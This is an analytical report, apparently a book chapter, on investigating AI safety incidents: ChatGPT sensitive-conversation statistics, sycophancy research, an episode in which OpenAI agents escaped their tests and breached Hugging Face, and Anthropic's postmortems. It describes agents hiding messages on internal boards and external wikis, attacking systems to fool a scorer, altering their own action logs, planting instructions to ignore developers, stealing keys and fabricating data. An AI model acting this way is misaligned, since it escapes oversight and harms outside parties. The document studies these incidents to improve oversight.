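OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how common such conversations are. The company worked with outside clinicians to write guides describing warning signs and good and bad answers, then applied the guides to a sample of real conversations. The table also shows how an October 2025 update to GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, performed on deliberately difficult cases.

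| | Share of weekly users | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated test score, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. They measure how many users show the signs, many of whom would have been in distress even if they had not used ChatGPT.

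Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users would find 630 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The raw count would give a rate of 0.16%, when the true rate is 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but does not give its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether its estimates are too high or too low.

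Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, since that range covers everyone who might be vulnerable and OpenAI counted only people already showing signs in a given week. Altman said serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states.

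OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety tests for new models. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results of both tests for the August version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released before adding these tests. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores in the table were expected and don't represent ordinary use.

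Clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score above 90% mainly shows that the model follows OpenAI's written guides. The addendum also reports checks for side effects. Scores improved in ten of eleven other categories of disallowed content and fell by less than a point in the remaining one, extremism. The rate of made-up answers on a factual quiz rose from 49% to 52%.

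### Lawsuits and the limits of attribution

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. According to the Associated Press, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

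By 1 December 2026, California courts were coordinating 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight other states did so in October. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was building dependency, and also mention that OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

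Counterfactual replay can only partly establish cause. Engineers can run a saved conversation through another version of the model and see whether its next answer is safer. But a different answer would have changed what the user wrote next, and replay cannot establish whether that person would have lived.

The lawsuits and the October estimates do not fit easily into OpenAI's formal framework for severe risks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which mainly refers to influence operations and similar campaigns. Its examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so it might not cover a hazard that kills people one at a time in separate conversations. OpenAI's separate incident response plan is broader and allows reports from users and the press, so staff could still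 investigate such deaths as safety incidents.

### What later models show

Outside experts found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Nina Vasan directs a Stanford laboratory that compared the two models. She praised GPT-5's specific advice to people with different conditions but told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it missed harmful patterns that emerged over many messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

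OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) returns to this weakness. A request may look harmless until it is read alongside something the user wrote in an earlier conversation. A separate model therefore writes short "safety summaries" of worrying conversations, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses in difficult tests spanning several conversations rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If the starting rate were 50%, a 39% relative increase would raise it to about 70%.

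The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate one could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary user as dangerous. The work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, although delusion and emotional reliance also often build up gradually.

OpenAI made the two new tests part of its review before release, starting with GPT-5.1, and has since adapted them for speech. On difficult synthetic prompts, OpenAI found that its GPT-Live-1 voice model scored 0.84 for mental health, up from 0.57 for its previous voice system, and 0.91 for emotional reliance, up from 0.72. A score of 0.84 means the model still failed about one in six of the mental health prompts.

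Other companies' models have been sycophantic too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic exchange made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 49% figure may not hold for the newest ones.

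### Finding a failure that nobody listed

Developers can write a test for sycophancy once they know to look for it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method for finding failures they have not thought of. OpenAI applies this method to past conversations from users whose settings allow it.

First, a reasoning model acting as a judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. It then checks whether ChatGPT did anything that could explain the change, quotes the evidence and describes the likely effect on the user. Finally, a model groups similar findings into clusters so that staff can see patterns spread over thousands of conversations. Staff can compare each cluster with the Model Spec and decide whether it needs a new rule, a new test or urgent action, much as the hospital compared complaints with its hazard log.

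One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and its code deleted entire rows. Someone reading only the code might have seen nothing wrong, but the user later reported that all the data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In a third, it ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help, and the repetition made a harmless offer maddening.

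Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone, although nobody had told the judges what to expect. This is a useful check on the judges, but it can't measure how many unknown faults they miss. As a judge, GPT-5 detected problems more accurately than the older o3 model, which did better than o1.

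A factor of two is enough to guide a search but leaves most violations outside it. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations. If violations are twice as likely there as elsewhere, the share of all violations that the search can reach is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.05}{2 \times 0.05 + 0.95} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The judge would never read the conversations containing the other 90%. That may not matter for discovering a new kind of failure, since a few examples can be enough, but it matters a great deal for estimating how common the failure is.

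The method is also weak at detecting harm to people outside the conversation. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking somebody for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge found it only because the message described the user's distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. It would probably have missed a scam message that expressed no distress.

The largest gap is harm that pleases the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem was severe potential for distorting beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher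 share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and the conversation showed signs of harm, often because those users said they regretted it. Users who regret sending a message can complain about it, but someone who believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

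A developer can partly close this gap by running the judge on a random sample of conversations, whatever the user's mood. By the rule of three, a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure of a kind that occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000. The developer could also sample conversations in which the user becomes unusually enthusiastic or stays for many hours. Both approaches work only if the judge detects the harm, and a judge trained on the same ratings as the chatbot may rate the same flattery as acceptable.

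### When the same ratings train and test the model

In April 2025, OpenAI trained the model on user ratings and then relied partly on user ratings to decide whether the training had worked. The second step could not catch a mistake in the first. Suppose that in 5% of conversations a user wants approval for a bad idea, and that users give a thumbs-up 90% of the time if the chatbot approves and 50% of the time if it objects. If training on ratings raises the share of these ideas the model approves from 20% to 80%, the thumbs-up rate in these conversations rises from 58% to 82%, and the mistake looks like an improvement.

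Harmful approval has then risen from 1% to 4% of all conversations. The overall share of thumbs-up ratings has also risen, by

$$0.05 \times (0.8 - 0.2) \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. In an A/B test the new model looks better, and the more harmful approval it gives, the better it looks. The check shared the model's blind spot, as the hospital clinicians' check did.

The experiments support the example's main assumption. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Return visits therefore have the same flaw as ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of increasing daily users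 by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looks at whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. People can also return because they have become dependent on it.

Training a model to be harmless as well as helpful does not automatically solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited answers likely to undermine users' judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. They then chose among the answers using a preference model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed how common harmful answers were.

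The evidence used to approve an update therefore has to include something the training did not optimise. Expert testers provided such evidence in April 2025. Sheahan's method can too, but only while OpenAI keeps users' mood out of the reward, as it says it does. If worsening mood lowered a model's score, the model could learn to keep people cheerful, and the judge would have fewer conversations to examine. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight would help with advice that people come to regret. It would do less for delusions, because most of the users in Sharma and colleagues' data who had acted on false beliefs still held them. To learn about those cases, a developer needs reports from people such as relatives and clinicians, who can see how the user is doing outside the chat.

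## The warnings before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before the company's most serious incident involving agents. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public version.

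The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on isolation to contain them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists risks that this isolation was supposed to control, and the list is the nearest public equivalent to a hazard log. It includes unauthorised network traffic and poor visibility of a model's network activity. It does not include separate agents working together, although OpenAI intended to keep most agents apart.

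### Four warnings

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that they were supposed to use only for installing software. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the service to exchange messages and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said how the team classed these events or what it did next. In a later statement, published in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend) "largely as a research question". The team may therefore have regarded the events as an expected research finding. There was evidence to class them as both a failed control, because agents had reached the internet, and a new hazard, because agents were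 cooperating.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the message board and the service behind it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI gives no reason, but they may have thought scanning was normal in a test of hacking. In effect, the staff classified the activity as "expected", although the evidence again supported classifying it as a failed control and a new hazard. Agents had gained administrator access to the software service the day before, and a longer investigation might have discovered this.

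Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made the service fail. The next day responders found the administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's developer. This was competent security work, and describing the problem as a "failed control" was correct but incomplete. The leaders of the response were unaware of the message board and its significance. Their repair resembled the one at Davis-Besse in 1977, where engineers fixed the relief valve's circuit but nobody corrected the operators' training.

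OpenAI accepted the risk again when it restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It had good reason to wait, because the research model had been training while the message board and internet access were available, and rebuilding the service could not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI's list of events also includes three blocked attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. This is weak evidence that the repair worked, since a barrier that fails 63% of the time would still block three attempts in a row about one time in 20. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

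The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI did not use the triage categories below, so the third column gives the category that matches what its staff did.

| Warning | Days before the breach | Outcome chosen | Outcome the facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: team sees message board and internet access | About 46 | Expected | Failed control and new hazard |
| 27 June: alert about network scanning | 14 | Expected | Failed control and new hazard; stop the run |
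| 4–5 July: outage and administrator access | 6 | Failed control | Failed control and new hazard |
| 7 July: tests restart | 4 | Risk acceptable after repair | Both entries open until someone had tested the repair |

OpenAI was also slow to recognise the breach. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July agents set off an alert by attacking OpenAI's systems, and a day later staff found evidence linking them to Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company did not know about its agents' breach for a week.

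### Why nobody connected the warnings

The July response covered what a security engineer would ask about a compromised server, which is how the intruder got in and whether that way is now closed. An alignment researcher would also have asked why the agents were breaking in at all, what they had learned from it, and whether they would look for another way. Another team had the observation that should have prompted these questions, and the staff who had seen the message board on 27 June had already decided that it did not justify stopping a run.

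OpenAI's governance framework has a section on detecting and triaging critical safety incidents. But its incident response plan had no protocol for misalignment, so no one was required to treat agents leaving each other notes as an incident. OpenAI concedes that agents' behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incident.

The company could also have spotted a trend in its training records. When it reviewed them after the breach, it found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the runs that produced the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also risen sharply. Had the company tracked either rate in June, it could have used it as a safety performance indicator, much as Waymo's engineers used the rate at which their cars passed school buses.

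OpenAI is inconsistent about how far to blame its staff. It wrote in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but used "could" in the technical report it published the same day. For the alert of 27 June, "should" is the better word, because the responders had understood what the agents were doing and did not need hindsight to see that the isolation had failed.

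### Impossible tasks and an imagined examiner

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. The two causes are hard to separate because an agent that can't solve its task has more reason to use its full allowance.

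The same pattern had appeared in training. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to break out. A hazard log could list the cause as an impossible task, a large allowance and no acceptable way to give up.

The research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' motives at OpenAI's request. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed an automated scorer would check their records and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly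 to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check their records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

OpenAI gives a simpler motive in its technical report: the agents were looking for solutions online. In the report's summary, OpenAI comes closer to Wijk and colleagues' account by acknowledging that most agents already had the answer and were worrying about the scorer. The motive affects the remedy, because a developer could hide the answers better from agents that only want answers, but agents that want to fool an examiner will keep looking for ways to do it.

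The two accounts also differ on how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, cannot be solved in the intended way. That is more than the 198 that no model had solved. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct answer, even if the model had not obtained it in the intended way.

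Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. Developers therefore can't rely on agents to report each other.

### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The investigators therefore could not assess the triage, and almost everything the public knows about the four warnings comes from OpenAI.

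OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also disclose that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their findings. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

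The investigators' access grew as they found gaps. By the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which later checks suggested covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,200 transcripts that it had selected by a simple search, some of which they already had. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and could trace 99 to an agent in their collection.

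The investigators learned only on their last visit that some agents had altered the records of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the record of at least one action differed from what the agent had done. The cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones, since successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

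This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The accounts are compatible if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report establishes whether they are. The hospital team in the earlier example could trust its saved drafts because the model could not change them afterwards. An investigator studying an agent's actions needs at least one record that the agent cannot access.

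The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, though the same model had powered some of the attacking agents. It missed data, reported nonexistent differences between datasets, and described one agent's malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no case in which the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

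They also could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they could not use counterfactual replay to find out what had triggered its behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar events and retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, required by law if companies will not grant it. Wijk and colleagues consider their own access an excellent precedent. It did lead to findings that OpenAI's report lacks, but investigators cannot explain why a company missed its warnings if they may not ask how it handled them.

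### From findings to requirements

Most of OpenAI's main corrective actions respond to a specific failure.

| Finding | New requirement |
|---|---|
| What staff saw in May and June did not shape the July response | Set severity levels that determine which behaviour staff must escalate, including agents coordinating across separate runs |
| A run continued after a genuine alert | For the most severe alerts, pause unless responders can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
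| Monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests | Run them whenever a model at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing |
| Tests restarted while the new hazard was still open | Name who can stop a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart |
| No test measured whether a model would attack systems outside its task | Add one, based on ExploitGym |
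| Agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks | Reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely |

The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running, and the alert was genuine. The rule might also have limited the damage on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and by 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, on OpenAI's own systems. Responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37.

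But the rule covers only the most severe alerts. If OpenAI's scheme rates network scanning as routine during a hacking test, an alert like the one on 27 June would not trigger the rule. The severity levels therefore matter more than the time limit, and OpenAI was still developing them when it published its report in August. False alarms could also tempt responders to dismiss severe alerts quickly. If OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for 1 in 1,000, responders will face 20 false alarms.

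OpenAI's target response time would have been short enough for this attack. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so a pause should follow within about an hour. The agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several server clusters. A faster attack could move too quickly for people to respond, and OpenAI is working on shutting tests down automatically if nobody answers an alert.

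Naming the person who approves a restart will help only if that person sees the open entries in the hazard log. On 7 July, someone who knew about the repaired service but not the message board could have approved the restart in good faith.

The new test measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. In early experiments, that rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave the model the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. The comparison is close to a counterfactual replay, but it changes the instructions and software together, so it can't separate their effects. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If it were 10%, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 run in 1,000, or 20 attempts among 20,000 agents, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to help hundreds of others. The test also uses the benchmark on which the problem appeared,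 so a good score is weak evidence about how agents behave in other work.

OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly, removed the shared software service from them, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Stricter isolation helps even if staff misjudge the next alert.

### A day's warning in hindsight

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They disguised their actions, but the outside investigators found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning.

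The estimate is also biased in the monitors' favour, because OpenAI had tuned them to recognise the kinds of behaviour in this incident before testing them on it. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in the tuning, or staged escapes that the monitoring team did not know about. OpenAI would also need to publish the monitors' false alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every run would also have detected this incident.

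An earlier alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI's staff had an alert 14 days before the breach and evidence of a serious compromise six days before it. Better monitoring would have given them one more warning, after they had misjudged the earlier ones. The monitors' effectiveness therefore depends on the new rules for escalating and pausing.

### The German wiki

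From May, some of OpenAI's agents also left messages outside its systems, using DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as another message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that these agents were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, and kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout*, outside researchers discovered the activity in late August and counted more than 15,000 edits.

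Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. The company said it had considered the case similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared. A spokesperson added that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that incident report.

This event was triaged by its resemblance to a known one. An event that matches a known one should still be counted, and here the agents had also broken a rule against writing to the internet and left a stranger to clean up after them. Both were signs that a control had failed, whatever the event resembled.

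It is unclear when OpenAI learned of the wiki. Reuters first reported that officials had learned of it some weeks before its story in early September, probably too late to prevent the July breach. A follow-up story, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, says the company kept quiet for months. If that is right, the wiki may have been a fifth warning.

The full extent is also uncertain. In the follow-up, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents had used between May and July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers had not yet linked most of the newer finds to any company. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

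### A process for disclosure

OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. That is partly true, because a disused wiki full of agents' messages fits none of the legal reporting categories neatly. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the standard that the company announced on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready, within 12 if they need a minor investigation, and later if they need a larger one. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if their request for disclosure is overruled.

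The process gives a team that notices something odd, as one did in May, a way to reach people who should recognise what it means. It also favours disclosure when the importance of a case is uncertain, which would have covered the wiki. Its weak point is the slowest track, which will generally apply to complex cases involving other organisations. Fried and Sabin give no deadline for that track, although outsiders need information most urgently in those cases. OpenAI may publish an initial notice sooner, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

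OpenAI disclosed six more cases on the same day. In one, an unreleased model put instructions to ignore its developers in summaries that it would read later. OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions. In another, a model could not find the earnings data it needed, searched public code for other people's access keys, and finally made up the figures.

The Hugging Face timeline should start with the oldest case, in October 2025, when models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. This happened again in January. The models were trying to get citations or image-search results. These uploads were precursors, though they may have seemed trivial, because a model had sent material outside its working environment to finish a task. The first uploads came seven months before anyone at OpenAI is known to have seen the message board.

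## Finding the cause of Claude's failures in model, prompt or surrounding system

Anthropic had its own security incidents in 2026. Unlike the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, it could rerun the models involved, and the results changed its explanation. In July it mainly blamed a badly configured test, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A year earlier, by contrast, when users complained that Claude had become worse, the cause was entirely in the software that ran it.

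### Candidate causes and the records that separate them

An engineer usually can't find the cause of a bad answer from the answer alone. If the hospital's assistant omits a drug, the model may have overlooked it, an update may have changed the prompt, or the chart may never have reached the model. Checking each possibility requires a different record and a different test.

| Possible cause | Record needed | Test |
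|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Exact copy of the model | Give another model the same input |
| Change of version | Dated log of every change | Run the old and new versions side by side |
| Sampling (the partly random choice of each word) | Random seed and settings | Rerun many times |
| System prompt | Full text | Remove one line at a time |
| User's input | Whole conversation | Reword the request |
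| Retrieved content | Each document as the model received it | Remove or replace the document |
| Tools | Versions, permissions, every call and result | Replay with a corrected result |
| Serving software | Server, hardware and software build for each request | Send the same request to another server |
| Human setup | Network settings and instructions at the time | Correct the setting and rerun |

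Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, arrange such causes in a chain. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, training method, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model, its user and its tools). Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the available information. These lead to "cognitive errors", in which the agent overlooks an input, misinterprets it, makes a poor decision or carries out a good decision badly. The term describes only observable behaviour, which still needs explaining. Serving software is not among the paper's four main system factors, though Ezell and colleagues stress that their list is incomplete.

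They recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning, with timestamps and version numbers. For each tool, the record should show what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after.

Investigators can use a model's written reasoning to tell apart causes that otherwise look identical. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious email containing a hidden command could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the command as malicious or had recognised it and complied anyway. Making the model better at recognising malicious commands would fix only the first problem.

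### Three faults behind one complaint

In August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the reports to three overlapping faults in the company's serving software.

| Fault | Dates | What went wrong | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | From 5 August; first fix 4 September | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation |
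| Server configuration | 25 August to 2 September | Unlikely words sometimes received a high probability | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, or errors in code |
| Compiler | From 25–26 August; fixes 4–12 September | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | The same prompt worked once and failed the next time |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

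Anthropic's standard tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A small share of bad requests is also hard to detect in an average. Suppose a faulty server cuts a test score from 90% to 70%. If it handles 0.8% of requests, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, and engineers would need roughly 280,000 questions before the change and as many after it to distinguish that fall from chance. If it handles 16%, the average falls by 3.2 points, and about 700 questions each time would be enough.

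User reports were more sensitive but hard to interpret. The three faults produced different symptoms, at different rates, on different hardware, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the failed conversations. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff had no established way to compare them with recent infrastructure changes and did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

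The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A fault in the weights should have appeared wherever the same model ran, so if staff had sorted the reports by platform, a difference this large would have pointed to the serving software.

The diagnosis also took several attempts. On 9 September Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found and resolved two faults. Three days later the company added another model to those affected by one of the faults, and the post-mortem of 17 September described three faults. The compiler fault was especially hard to find because a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it. Engineers removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as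 a precaution.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality tests on the servers that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who objected that the company was relying on broad evaluations of the model where it also needed unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism fits the compiler fault best, since a unit test could check that the most probable word had not been dropped without judging the quality of an answer. Quality tests on live servers would have been more useful against the routing fault.

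### The same weights in a worse product

In spring 2026, users again reported a decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes, all outside the model's weights. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers.

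Programmers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, which largely ruled out the weights and the serving software. Anthropic says it could confirm this immediately. Finding the causes took longer because the company's own use of the tool and its tests did not at first reproduce the complaints, and two unrelated internal changes hid the reasoning bug from staff.

Engineers found the prompt fault by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and measuring the effect with a broader set of tests than they had run before the release. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for two models, and the company removed the line responsible on 20 April. It now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately. The tests it had promised in 2025 were for the servers, which did not cause this decline.

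### What Anthropic concluded in July

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during exercises in which they had to find a secret hidden on another computer. The prompt described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them with access.

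Opus 4.7 took data from a real company after misidentifying it as the exercise's fictional target, which had the same name. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. The host removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. An internal research model entered a company's systems but stopped after identifying the company as real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) It had reasonable grounds for this, since the prompt contained a false statement about the network, the exercise called for an attack, and such exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising a real system and that Mythos 5 had gone too far. But it generally accepted the models' written reasoning as evidence of what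 they believed, and it was cautiously optimistic because the newest model had stopped.

### What the replays changed

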